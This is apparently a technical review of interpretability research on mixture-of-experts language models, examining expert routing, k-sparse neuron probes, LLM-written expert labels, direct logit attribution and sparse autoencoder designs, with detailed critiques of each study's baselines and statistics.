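If routing follows the geometry of the hidden states, experts will match human subject categories only where the hidden states do. Wang and colleagues compared the experts that three MoE models used on solutions that 60 reasoning models wrote to 30 competition mathematics problems. Two solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than two solutions to different problems by the same model. The habits of the model that wrote a solution therefore affected routing at least as much as the problem did.

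Wording and format may explain this result. It shows that the mathematical problem is a poor label for the experts, but not whether features of style would be a good one. SAE latents can represent stylistic features, so the findings of Wang and colleagues and those of Lasy and colleagues are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. The hidden state's own features explain an expert moderately well, but subject matter explains it poorly.

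Routing also depends on context. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to mostly the same experts in an everyday sentence and in a passage about programming, but later layers sent it to increasingly different ones. The first layer's router reads something close to the word itself, while later routers also read what attention has added from the surrounding text.

The choice of text can determine which experts a researcher observes. In the deeper layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and an encyclopaedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. The patterns diverged once the model began to answer the question. Wang and colleagues removed all but 12 of the 32 experts in up to two of the last layers. This raised the loss by less than 10% on prompts alone, but by far more when the text included the model's answers. A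 pooled probe or SAE trained only on prompts would get little data from the experts that these layers use when the model writes.

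## Reading the neurons inside an expert

A researcher who reads the neurons inside experts has to know which expert ran, because the order of the neurons in each expert is arbitrary. Their signs are arbitrary too. Flipping the sign of one row of W_up and the matching column of W_down reverses that neuron's activation on every input without changing the output. Even if two experts had a neuron that responds to French text in the same position, its activation could still be positive in one and negative in the other, which is the worst case for a pooled probe.

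Swish acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are still not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) call such coordinates a privileged basis in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. Each expert in an MoE layer has its own privileged basis.

Training could still have left similar neurons in similar positions. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by comparing the weights of experts in three models and searching for the reordering that made each pair of experts as similar as possible. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, the best order was uncorrelated with the original one (the rank correlation was about 0), and the cosine similarities stayed around 0.01 even after matching. Matching random vectors would give cosines at least as high. Lo and colleagues also matched the three weight matrices separately,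 which allowed more freedom than a real correspondence between neurons would.

Mixtral 8x7B is an exception. The best neuron order for matching its experts was close to the original order (rank correlation 0.75). Cosine similarities were mostly 0.2 to 0.4 between experts, and about 0.6 between each expert and the feed-forward layer of the dense model Mistral 7B. Lo and colleagues suspect a special initialisation. If the experts started as copies of one dense layer, neurons in the same position may still do related things in every expert, and a pooled probe on raw neurons would make more sense in Mixtral than in other models.

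Experts can also produce similar outputs from unrelated neurons. Lo and colleagues passed each token through every expert in a layer, including the unselected ones. On a six-word phrase, Grok-1's experts gave highly similar outputs, although the cosines between their weights were near zero. In DeepSeekMoE, most outputs were about perpendicular but much more alike in the last layer, where the output matrix most strongly constrains experts to use a common code. A high cosine between whole outputs is weak evidence that experts share a code for any one concept, because it could come from a component that they add to every token.

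### Sparse probes on one expert at a time

Herbst and colleagues ran the largest study of expert neurons so far. They used the k-sparse probes introduced earlier. Each probe is a logistic regression on the k neurons whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples. If a concept is spread over many neurons, the probe does badly at k = 1 and improves as k grows.

Gurnee and colleagues developed the method on seven dense models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found many overlapping features in the early layers and apparently dedicated neurons, such as one for Python code, mostly in the middle layers. They also warned that they could not conclusively show that a neuron was monosemantic. A probe shows that a neuron separates the positive examples from the chosen negative ones, but the neuron may also respond to something the dataset doesn't contain.

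Herbst and colleagues applied k-sparse probing to six MoE models and six dense ones, pairing them by active parameters where possible. The last two columns of the table show how many components they could search for a concept, calculated from the models' layers and experts.

| MoE model | Active experts | Neurons per expert | Dense partner | Experts searched | Dense layers searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
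| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 1,024 | OLMo-1B | 1,024 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 768 | Qwen3-4B | 6,144 | 36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 2,880 | Ministral-3-3B | 768 | 26 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 66 | 1,536 | Llama-3.2-3B | about 1,800 | 28 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 65 | 1,536 | Llama-3.2-3B | about 3,000 | 28 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 8 | 14,336 | Pythia-12B | 256 | 36 |

The 58 concepts are 16 parts of speech, 12 features of LaTeX documents, 20 features of program code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive. They trained probes with k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 on every dense layer and every expert, using three quarters of the tokens, and tested them on the rest. An expert's probe used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. For each concept and k, they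 report the F1 score of the best layer, which in MoE models is the layer containing the best expert.

MoE experts often scored nearly as high at k = 1 as they did at any k, while the dense models did clearly worse at k = 1 and only partly caught up as k grew. The MoE model scored higher on nearly every concept, and its scores varied less between concepts. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with seven times as many active parameters. Among the MoE models, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates a sixteenth.

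Herbst and colleagues give these scores only as curves. The scale runs from 0.80 to 0.95 in the chart for the OLMo models and from 0.90 to 1.00 in the chart comparing levels of sparsity, so the differences among MoE models are probably small.

### Choosing the best of a thousand experts

Reporting the best component's score favours the model with more components. OLMo-1B has 16 chances to produce a good probe for a concept, and OLMoE has 1,024. The paper describes no separate validation data, so the reported scores appear to be the same test scores used to choose the best expert.

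Small test sets make this worse. The average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 156 for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. Suppose every probe had a true accuracy of 85%. By luck alone, the best of 16 dense probes would score about 87%, and the best of 1,024 expert probes about 93%. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 6,144 experts with about 78 test tokens each, the best expert probe would score about 98%. These figures assume that all experts are equally good and that their errors are independent, so they are close to a worst case. If one expert is much better than the rest, luck matters much less.

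Selection also favors MoE models at k = 1, and more test data would not remove this advantage. The rule for selecting neurons ignores how much a neuron's activation varies, so a noisy neuron with large activations can rank above a clean detector with small ones. The rule picks only one neuron in a dense layer, but in an OLMoE layer it picks 64, one per expert, and the final choice among them is based on F1. A fairer comparison would split each OLMo-1B layer into eight groups of 1,024 neurons, probe each group separately and take the best result.

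The comparison with OLMo-7B controls for total parameters but not for the number of neurons. OLMoE has about 1.05 million expert neurons, while OLMo-7B has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons. Herbst and colleagues credit sparse routing rather than raw capacity, but a model with three times as many neurons also has more available to represent single concepts.

The trend with sparsity depends a lot on Mixtral, the only model that activates a quarter of its experts. Mixtral also has by far the largest experts and the fewest of them, and it was the only model run with 8-bit weights. If its experts did start as copies of a dense layer, they may also have inherited that layer's polysemantic neurons.

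### How the router changes the class balance

Herbst and colleagues balanced positive and negative examples before they filtered the tokens by expert, and the filter can undo the balance. If a share p of an expert's tokens is positive, a classifier that always answers "yes" has perfect recall and precision p, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A classifier that always predicts the positive class has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of positive tokens. The score is 0.67 for p = 0.5 and 0.95 for p = 0.9. If an expert receives 450 nouns and 50 other tokens, a logistic regression on a useless neuron would learn to predict "noun" every time and score about 0.95 at k = 1. Choosing the expert with the highest F1 therefore tends to pick experts with lopsided data. A constant prediction reaches 0.90, the bottom of the scale from 0.90 to 1.00, once 82% of the tokens are positive.

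Selection and lopsided data together could produce all the main results: scores near the maximum at k = 1, little variation between concepts, and higher scores in models with more and narrower experts. But they may not have, and the filter can also make the task harder. In an expert that processes mostly LaTeX, the task is distinguishing superscripts from other LaTeX, whereas a dense layer also gets easy negative examples from ordinary prose.

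The appendices cover the models, datasets and concepts in detail, but they contain no control for either problem. They don't give the share of positives after filtering or compare the probes with a constant answer. Gurnee and colleagues checked their F1 scores against the Matthews correlation coefficient, which gives no credit for a constant answer, and found largely the same results. But they studied dense models, where no router had filtered the tokens.

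One control would address both problems. For each expert, a researcher could shuffle the concept labels among that expert's own tokens and then repeat the whole search, including the choice of the best expert. Shuffling keeps the class shares, the sample sizes and the number of candidates, so the best score on shuffled labels shows how much these factors contribute. The dense models would need the same control. I can only guess at the result, but the toy networks described earlier also had less superposition in their experts, so a smaller effect would probably remain.

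### Readable in each expert, uncompared between experts

Even with these problems, it is reasonable to conclude that many simple concepts can be read within an expert, often from very few neurons. The study doesn't establish whether different experts encode the same concept in the same way, because each probe is used on only one expert.

Several experts seem to contain the same concepts. For each concept and layer, Herbst and colleagues counted the experts whose F1 was at least 95% of the best expert's. Their chart scales reach about 40 experts for OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so for at least some concepts, a large part of the layer was nearly as good as the best expert. Lopsided data could also inflate this count. But if the count is roughly right, one layer contains dozens of detectors for the same concept, and each could write the concept in its own direction.

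The best expert's probe is a poor detector on its own because it misses nouns that the router doesn't send to that expert. If the expert receives 20% of all nouns and its probe detects 95% of those, the probe detects 19% of the nouns in the text. A complete detector needs a record of the router's choices and a probe for every expert that processes nouns.

The neurons that the k = 1 probes select would allow a direct test of the shared-basis assumption. Suppose the search picks neuron j in expert A and neuron l in expert B for the same concept. Their activations aren't comparable, but their output columns d_Aj and d_Bl both lie in the residual stream's space. A researcher could give each column the sign of its neuron's mean difference, which removes the arbitrary signs, and compute

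cos(s_A d_Aj, s_B d_Bl)

where s_A and s_B are those signs. Values near 1 would show that the two experts write the concept in the same direction. Values near 0.02 in magnitude would be typical of random directions, and clearly negative values would point to opposite codes. The test costs almost nothing once the probes exist, although a low cosine would leave open whether other neurons in the two experts write a shared direction.

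### Labelling whole experts

The second half of the study treats an entire expert as the unit to explain. Herbst and colleagues argue that if an expert's neurons are fairly monosemantic and the router sends it related inputs, the expert should have a function that can be described.

To find text on which an expert matters, they measure the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream,

g_i ‖E_i(x)‖

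because an expert with a high gate weight may still output almost nothing. They ran about two million tokens through each model in 32-token passages, scored each passage by its highest value on any token, and kept the top 40 for each expert. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, received 20 of these passages, together with the three tokens that the expert most promoted at each of its strongest activations. It then wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A second instance of the same model got the label and 20 new passages, ten from this expert and ten from others in the layer, and judged which ones fitted.

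The researchers labelled about 1,100 experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and those for Qwen3 often exceeded 0.9. The classes are balanced, so always predicting the positive class would score only 0.67. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX formulas, another completes role-playing game terms, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

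These scores apply to the passages where an expert is most active. Forty passages are fewer than one in a thousand of those the models processed, and the ten positive test passages come from the same forty. If experts cover many unrelated topics, as *RouterInterp* argues, a short label based on the most active passages would miss most of those topics. The prompt also tells the labelling model to look for what the passages have in common. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", and the model produced a label about abbreviations, which scored 0.46 and missed the expert's work on word beginnings, file paths and web addresses.

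Labels can also be too general to tell experts apart. In layer 4 of ERNIE, at least four experts have labels about the middle parts of words in proper nouns and technical terms. These experts may divide the work in a way the labels don't show, or they may all do the same thing, possibly in different codes.

### Reading experts through the output matrix

High label scores don't show that an expert affects the model's predictions. To measure that effect, Herbst and colleagues use direct logit attribution. It estimates what an expert adds to the score of a next token t as g_i (o_t·E_i(x)), the product used earlier for the last layer. The method replaces the final normalisation with a linear approximation around the model's actual final state. Everything after E_i(x) is then linear, so the contributions of a layer's experts add up to the layer's contribution.

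The test uses ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers. Gemini wrote 20 test cases for each expert from its label alone. Each case has a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". The researchers checked the cases by hand and ranked all 64 experts in the layer by their contribution to the target.

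The labelled expert ranked among the top eight in most cases, but almost any selected expert would, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer and the others contribute exactly zero. On prompts written for other experts, the labelled expert was not selected in 80% of cases, compared with 87.5% if the router chose at random. Its high selection rate on matching prompts, where chance would give 12.5%, is evidence that the labels predict routing. Evidence about its effect on the target word must come from how often it ranked first, which appears only in a chart.

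Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but they didn't change anything inside the model. A causal test would be to remove the expert's output and measure the drop in the target's probability. They recommend such ablations for anyone relying on the labels. An ablation could give a different result, because later layers can amplify, cancel or replace the expert's output.

Direct logit attribution also assumes the shared basis that the separate probes avoided. It reads all experts along the same row o_t, and it treats early layers as if they already used the last layer's directions. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that such readings are noisy in early layers, yet one of the three layers they tested is layer 4 of OLMoE's 16. The readings can be misleading. For example, one Qwen3 expert halfway through the model responds to explanations and general truths on any subject, but the output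 matrix made it appear to promote almost only Chinese tokens. Its label, which scored 0.30, described philosophical and legal propositions. *MoE Lens* (Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) also tracks experts' contributions by decoding them early, so its results may have the same weakness.

The study's measure of specialisation also depends on the output matrix. Herbst and colleagues group the matrix's rows into 10 to 5,000 clusters of similar tokens, then use the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare the clusters an expert promotes with the average for its layer. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions without overlap. For the LaTeX expert, it rises from 0.049 with 10 clusters to 0.349 with 5,000. They take this pattern as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. But splitting a cluster can never lower the divergence,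 so one would expect a rise from almost any expert. A low value with 10 clusters is more informative, but only if the clusters correspond to subjects. The example cluster they give contains word stems such as "analys" and "synth".

Suppose experts A and B represent French text along directions u_A and u_B, and only later attention layers and experts use these signals. Neither direction has to raise the score of any particular word, so direct logit attribution could miss the role of both experts or return a list of unrelated tokens. Direct logit attribution can also make different encodings look alike. For example, two outputs of length 1 that each have a cosine of 0.2 with o_t add the same amount to the score of t, but their cosine with each other is only 0.04 if their remaining components are perpendicular.

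## One dictionary for all experts or one for each

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from the activations, so it can pick up signals that only later attention layers and experts use. Direct logit attribution misses these because it finds only signals that affect the logits directly through the output matrix. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a researcher can train one SAE on the sum of the experts' outputs or give each expert its own dictionary. A single dictionary may represent French with one latent across experts, but only if the experts encode it similarly enough. Separate dictionaries don't require this similarity, but the researcher then has to match latents between experts.

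### Dividing a latent among the experts

Zhuo and colleagues train one SAE on the sum, y, and then trace each latent back to the experts. This works because a linear measurement of y divides exactly into one share for each active expert. If w_l is latent l's row of the encoder matrix and b_l its offset, an active latent has the activation

f_l = w_l·y + b_l = Σ_i g_i (w_l·E_i(x)) + b_l

The offset b_l doesn't belong to any expert. The split still holds after ReLU or TopK, because they only determine whether the latent is active and don't change its value if it is.

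The next steps are less exact. Zhuo and colleagues set negative contributions to zero,

c_il = max(0, g_i (w_l·E_i(x)))

and divide each c_il by the total for the eight active experts. They average the resulting shares so that every token on which the latent is active counts equally, however strong the activation. If experts A, B and C contribute +3, +1 and −2 and the offset is zero, the activation is 2. A then gets a share of 75% and B 25%, although A alone contributed more than the whole activation. Negative contributions are awkward to include because an expert that suppresses a latent completely leaves no active latent to measure. On average, between 1.3 and 2.1 of the eight contributions were negative, depending on the layer.

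An expert "dominates" a latent if its average share is at least 0.2, so a latent can have at most five dominant experts.

### Few experts behind each latent

Zhuo and colleagues trained SAEs on layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, each with 2^20 latents, up to 100 of them active per token. They computed their statistics on 1.5 billion held-out tokens. At layer 30, the largest contributor to an active latent had an average share of 0.512 and the second largest 0.185. The two highest gate weights averaged 0.231 and 0.169, so contributions are much more concentrated than gate weights.

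However, the gate weights are too low a baseline, because if the eight experts' contributions vary at random, the largest will be well above average even if no expert is special. For eight independent draws from the same exponential distribution, the largest makes up 34% of the total on average. Uneven gate weights would raise this share. TopK also raises it by choosing latents with high activations, which favours cases where some expert happened to contribute a lot. A better baseline would repeat the measurement with random directions in place of w_l and keep only the tokens with the highest readings.

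The counts of dominant experts are more convincing because they are based on each expert's average share across many tokens. If a different expert ranked first on each token, these averages would even out and few experts would reach 0.2.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Latents with one or two | 89.9% | 85.1% | 92.7% |
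| Latents with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
| Median overlap of two experts' latents | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 |
| Largest overlap | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.317 |
| Variance explained by the SAE | 0.874 | 0.749 | 0.924 |

The overlap between two experts is the number of latents both dominate divided by the number at least one dominates. The median expert at layer 30 dominates about 7,400 latents, so an overlap of 0.0001 means two experts share only one or two. A tenth of the pairs account for 78.5% of the overlap at this layer.

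"One dominant expert" is a weaker condition than it sounds. An expert with a share of 0.25 is the only dominant one if all the others are below 0.2. Zhuo and colleagues point out that 0.2 is far above 1/128, the share each expert would have if all 128 contributed equally. But a latent that responds to something very narrow, such as one kind of import statement, fires on similar tokens, and the router probably selects much the same eight experts for all of them. If those eight contributed equally, each would have a share of 1/8. If one of them always had the highest gate weight, and contributions were proportional to gate weights, its share would be about 0.23, which is above the 0.2 threshold.

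These results cover only what the SAE reconstructs. Zhuo and colleagues take all their descriptions of experts from layer 30, the layer that the SAE reconstructs worst, with a quarter of the variance unexplained. The unexplained variance may be spread unevenly across experts, since the training loss puts little weight on experts with low gate weights. One expert at layer 30 dominates only 224 latents. It may have a narrow role, or the SAE may have missed most of its output. Measuring the reconstruction error separately for each expert's tokens would help to tell which.

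### A Java expert and a mixed one

To describe the experts, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 of each expert's dominated latents and had GPT-5.5 explain each one in a few words. They gave it five passages where the latent was most active, five random passages where it was active, and the tokens that the latent's direction raises or lowers through the output matrix. The random passages help because the most active ones are often similar and suggest too narrow an explanation.

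Expert 50 specializes in Java, with latents for "JDBC generated keys" and "ButterKnife Android imports". GPT-5.5 classified 86.7% of the latents sampled from Expert 50 as concerning Java development, compared with 1.9% of those sampled from the other 127 experts. The table gives the corresponding percentages for three more experts. Its last column estimates the share of each theme's latents that the expert dominates, assuming that all experts dominate the same number of latents.

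| Theme | On theme in this expert | On theme in the other experts | Estimated share of the theme's latents in this expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% | 26% |
| Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% | 15% |
| Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% | 24% |
| Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% | 6% |

For Java the estimate is 86.7 / (86.7 + 127 × 1.9), or about 26%. It is rough because it is sensitive to mistakes by the judging model, GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated latents, the figure would be about 43%. Even so, expert 50, which is mostly about Java, probably holds less than half of the Java latents. Expert 47, labeled "Chinese Java source code and technical documentation", holds some of the rest.

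One of Expert 72's two themes is exercise and health, and the other is algorithms and data structures. The tokens the router sends to it give little hint of the second theme. One of its latents fires only at the "less than or equal to" sign in a binary search, a standard method for finding an item in a sorted list. A list of tokens would include the sign but wouldn't show that it was part of a binary search.

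### Two reasons for having one dominant expert

A latent may have one dominant expert because the router sends every token that activates the latent to that expert, or because the SAE has split a concept into expert-specific copies, as it would if the experts' codes for that concept were perpendicular. In the second case, experts A and B might each have their own French latent instead of sharing one, and each latent would have a single dominant expert.

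Module-specific codes would therefore produce low overlap between experts, so finding it is no evidence against them. If two experts wrote French in the same way, both could contribute to one latent. The 23% of latents at layer 30 with exactly two dominant experts are better candidates for a shared code. But those experts could still have different codes, because an encoder row such as w_l = u_A + u_B responds to both experts even when their codes are perpendicular.

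A concept that many experts write in the same way would be hard to see in these counts. If 20 experts contributed equally to a latent for French, each would have a share of 0.05 and none would dominate. The 13.6% of latents without a dominant expert may include such concepts. The percentage may also understate their importance, because it counts each latent once, however often it fires. Weighting latents by how often they fire would show whether common concepts depend on a single expert as often as rare ones do.

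The figures contain some information about routing. An expert contributes nothing when the router doesn't select it, so a share of 0.6 means that the expert was active for at least 60% of the tokens on which the latent fired. But the share doesn't cover French tokens on which the latent didn't fire. If expert A's latent fires on only half of all French tokens, the other half may activate another expert's French latent or none.

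The dictionary has room for copies, with 8,192 latents for each expert, more than ten for each of the expert's 768 neurons. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs can split one feature over several latents, but they don't examine whether the splits follow the experts. Some of their results make this worth checking. Experts 83 and 105 both have labels about punctuation, and 77 and 107 both deal with text garbled by the wrong character encoding. These are among the 20 pairs with the most overlap at layer 30, yet across those 20 pairs, shared latents make up a median of only 12.3% of the sets. The remaining latents may divide the subject more finely, or some may be copies of one another.

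### How to search for duplicate latents

When each module encodes the same feature in its own way, the copies are hard to find with the usual methods. They would rarely fire together, so correlating their activations would miss them. Their directions also differ, so searching for latents with high cosine similarity would fail too. A researcher would have to start from the inputs that activate each latent.

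One could look for latents with similar explanations but different dominant experts, starting with pairs such as the two punctuation experts. Labelled text can then confirm the match. If l and m are both French latents, each should fire almost only on French text, and together they should cover more of it than either does alone. If the cosine between their decoder directions is near 1, the dictionary has stored the same direction twice, which is wasteful but compatible with a shared basis. A low cosine would make the pair a candidate for module-specific codes.

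The two latents could still reflect an ordinary split by subject. Suppose latent l responds to French recipes and latent m to French contracts, and the router sends cooking to expert A and law to expert B. The latents would differ in the same way as copies, although the experts might write French identically if given the same text. Large dictionaries also split concepts like this in dense models.

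Changing the expert while keeping the text fixed would distinguish between these explanations. On a token where A is active and l fires, the researcher replaces A's output with B's, keeping A's gate weight, and runs the encoder again. If l stops firing and m fires, the two latents are versions of one concept written by different experts. If l keeps firing, B writes enough of A's version to activate the same latent. If neither fires, B probably doesn't write the concept for this input.

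Forcing expert B to process a token that the router would never send to it may give misleading results. The best test tokens are therefore those for which A and B have nearly equal router scores, close to the cut-off between the eighth and ninth experts, because B would normally process very similar inputs. Replacing A with a randomly chosen expert would show how often l stops firing and m fires for other reasons.

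### A separate bank for each expert

Bistras and Johnson give each routed expert its own dictionary in their native-router SAE (NR-SAE). They applied it to layer 15 of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a 30-layer open-weight model from Google. The layer has 128 routed experts, of which 8 process each token. NR-SAE leaves out the layer's shared expert, which processes every token.

Each routed expert has a bank of 512 latents. When the model's router selects expert i, bank i acts as a small TopK SAE that reconstructs the expert's output E_i(x) as Ê_i. Up to four latents can be active in each of the eight selected banks, or up to 32 per token. The other 120 banks are inactive, so each token can use only 4,096 of the 65,536 latents. Bistras and Johnson keep the model's router frozen and don't train a second one.

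The reconstruction loss weights each expert's error by its gate weight before squaring. Explained variance is

1 − Σ ‖g_i (E_i(x) − Ê_i)‖² / Σ ‖g_i (E_i(x) − Ē)‖²

where Ē is the average output over all experts in the training data and the sums run over tokens and their active experts. This measures the outputs one by one. In an SAE on the summed output, errors for two experts can cancel, so the score is not comparable with Zhuo and colleagues' 0.749.

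A second version is a transcoder, in which each bank predicts its expert's output from the layer's common input x. Bistras and Johnson compared both versions with three controls that choose banks differently. Two of them choose the bank by the expert's rank when the eight active experts are sorted by gate weight, so any expert's outputs can go through any bank. The third has the same banks as NR-SAE but randomly reassigns them to experts for each passage.

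| How the bank is chosen | Banks × latents | Latents available per token | Reconstruction | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expert (NR-SAE) | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, wide banks | 8 × 8,192 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, narrow banks | 8 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| By expert, reassigned at random | 128 × 512 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

The wide rank banks have as many latents in total as NR-SAE, while the narrow ones have as many as NR-SAE makes available to each token. NR-SAE had the highest explained variance throughout, and its worst training run beat the best run of every control. Knowing which expert produced an output clearly helps a dictionary reconstruct it, but these results don't establish whether this is because the experts use different codes.

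### What the margins measure

The rank-based controls are the closest the study comes to a shared dictionary. A narrow rank bank has 512 latents for the outputs of all 128 experts, which would leave four per expert if every expert had a completely private code, compared with 512 per expert in NR-SAE. The narrow banks still reach an explained variance of 0.458, or 88% of NR-SAE's. This suggests that many experts write along common directions, unless a few experts with large outputs account for most of the variance. The common directions need not correspond to concepts, because experts may share a component that they add to almost every token.

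The control with random reassignment scores 0.131 lower than NR-SAE, but part of that gap comes from a shortage of data. Each of its 128 banks must learn a dictionary for all experts from about 625,000 outputs. A narrow rank bank has the same task and the same number of latents, but is trained on 10 million outputs. The two controls differ by 0.071, more than half of the gap, so the full gap overstates what is lost by pooling experts.

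Random reassignment does especially badly at prediction because each bank receives x, which is the same for all eight active experts, with no indication of which expert's output to predict. This problem is unrelated to codes. Rank banks have a milder form of it. The input does determine which expert has, say, the third-highest gate weight, but the bank would have to learn the router's rule to identify that expert. The reconstruction results are more relevant to the shared-basis assumption, because there the bank receives the output it has to rebuild.

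NR-SAE also has an advantage that doesn't depend on learning concepts. Each expert in this model has 704 neurons, so its output always lies in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions, a quarter of the residual stream's 2,816. A bank chosen by expert only has to represent that subspace. Bistras and Johnson note this and say they haven't measured how much of the margin it explains.

Experts with different subspaces can still use similar codes. Two random 704-dimensional subspaces of this space share no direction, but the closest pair of directions, one from each, has a cosine similarity of about 0.87. Two experts with unrelated subspaces could therefore represent French along similar directions, and training could bring those directions closer still.

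Differences between the experts' average outputs may also contribute to the margin. All four designs subtract the same average, taken over all experts. NR-SAE can then learn how each expert's own average differs from it, for example with a latent that is nearly always active. A rank bank would need latents for many experts to do the same. Subtracting each expert's average before training would remove this advantage, as it does for module-conditioned probes.

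Bistras and Johnson trained on only 10 million tokens, while Zhuo and colleagues used about 3.2 billion for each SAE. The wide rank banks have the most to learn from each token and might catch up with longer training, but their reconstruction deficit grew from about 0.03 at 2 million tokens to just under 0.04 at 10 million. NR-SAE's runs also came from an earlier experiment whose results were known, and the evaluation text had been used in developing the method. Bistras and Johnson say that either could favour NR-SAE.

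Bistras and Johnson haven't tested whether the latents mean anything to a person, or how well the language model works when the reconstructions replace the experts' outputs. The banks are also small for sparse dictionaries. With 512 latents for 704 neurons, a bank can't give every feature its own latent if the expert stores more features than it has neurons. A useful comparison would be to keep only the four neurons that contribute most to each expert's output, which requires no training. Bistras and Johnson suggest this test but haven't run it.

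The study has no SAE trained on the experts' summed output, y, so it can't show whether one dictionary or many would be better. A direct comparison would give both designs 65,536 latents, with 32 active, and measure how well they reconstruct y, using Σ_i g_i Ê_i as NR-SAE's reconstruction. The result would depend on whether experts represent the same concept in the same direction. If five active experts all represent French in the same direction, a single dictionary can represent their total with one latent, while NR-SAE needs one in each of the five banks. If the five directions differ, the single dictionary can still use one latent for a fixed combination of them, but would need more if the combination varies. Repeating the comparison with different numbers of active latents would show how many fewer the single dictionary needs, if any, to reconstruct y equally well.

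### Dictionaries with learned routers

Other SAEs are themselves mixtures of experts, even when the language model is dense. Switch SAE divides a large dictionary into banks and trains its own router to choose one bank for each activation. It does this to save computation, because the encoder has to evaluate only that bank's latents. NR-SAE has not saved computation so far. Training it took 10–16% more accelerator time than training with the wide rank banks, although each token has access to a sixteenth as many latents.

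In *Beyond Redundancy*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that different banks of Switch SAE often learn the same latents. They counted a latent as redundant if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any other latent's. Duplicates arise easily when only one bank is active at a time. If French recipes go to one bank and French contracts to another, both banks need a French latent, because neither can use the other's.

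Their remedy, Scale SAE, activates at least two banks and lets the latents in those banks compete for the same limited number of active places. One bank can then represent French while another represents cooking. Scale SAE also has a trainable factor ω that exaggerates the differences between the encoder rows in a bank. If w̄ is the bank's average row, the method replaces row w_j with

w̄ + (1 + ω)(w_j − w̄)

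Training always made ω positive. On layer 8 of GPT-2, a small dense model, activating two or more banks instead of one greatly reduced redundancy. With 16 active latents, the scaling factor then cut the share of redundant latents by more than half. Xu and colleagues also report that Switch SAE reconstructed activations no better than an ordinary TopK SAE using the same compute, though it had 32 times as many latents. Switch SAE had performed better at equal compute in its original evaluation, so the ranking may depend on how the models are trained.

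The remedy would not work for NR-SAE because, although eight of its banks are active at once, each has to reconstruct a different expert's output. If experts A and B both output a French feature, each of their banks needs its own latent for it. Bistras and Johnson mention the risk of duplicate latents but have not counted them.

Duplicate latents in different banks, with cosines above 0.9, would indicate that the experts write along the same directions, as the shared-basis assumption requires. Unrelated 704-dimensional subspaces rarely allow cosines above 0.87, so matches this close would be unlikely to arise by chance if the latents lie in their experts' subspaces. Finding few duplicates would be harder to interpret, because the experts might write different concepts or write the same ones in different directions. The researcher would then need to compare the latents' meanings to distinguish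 these cases.

Bistras and Johnson suggest another useful control: training a new router to choose among NR-SAE's 128 banks. This would show whether the model's own routing divides the outputs better than a learned router could, or only removes the need to train one.

### Coherent experts and mixed experts

The two studies measure different things, which may explain why *RouterInterp* finds that experts cover many unrelated topics and Zhuo and colleagues find a Java expert. *RouterInterp* looks for input features that predict whether the router selects an expert, while Zhuo and colleagues look for latents in the summed output to which the expert contributes a large share.

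An expert can process a token and contribute little to any active latent. Expert 50 probably does this often. With 8 of 128 experts active, it would receive 6.25% of all tokens if routing were perfectly balanced. Zhuo and colleagues note that about 17% of the training data of Llama 3, another language model, was code. In a similar mixture, Java would have to make up more than a third of all code to fill expert 50's share. The routing on their text may be less even, but the expert very likely processes many tokens that are unrelated to Java. A study of selection would include those tokens, while a list of dominated latents leaves them out wherever other experts contribute more.

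The 86.7% figure also gives a latent for a single Android library the same weight as one that fires on all Java code. This favours rare, specific latents, so the figure doesn't mean that 86.7% of the expert's work concerns Java.

*RouterInterp* directly compares the two kinds of description. It applies the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, which starts from passages where the expert's output vector is longest, and tests whether the labels predict when the expert is selected. The labels' average F1 was 0.383 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.305 on OLMoE-1B-7B, compared with 0.492 and 0.602 for explanations based on input latents. On OLMoE, the labels did worse than simple lists of common tokens, and 19% of them were so narrow that they scored zero. A label may accurately describe an expert's strongest outputs and still miss most of the tokens the expert processes.

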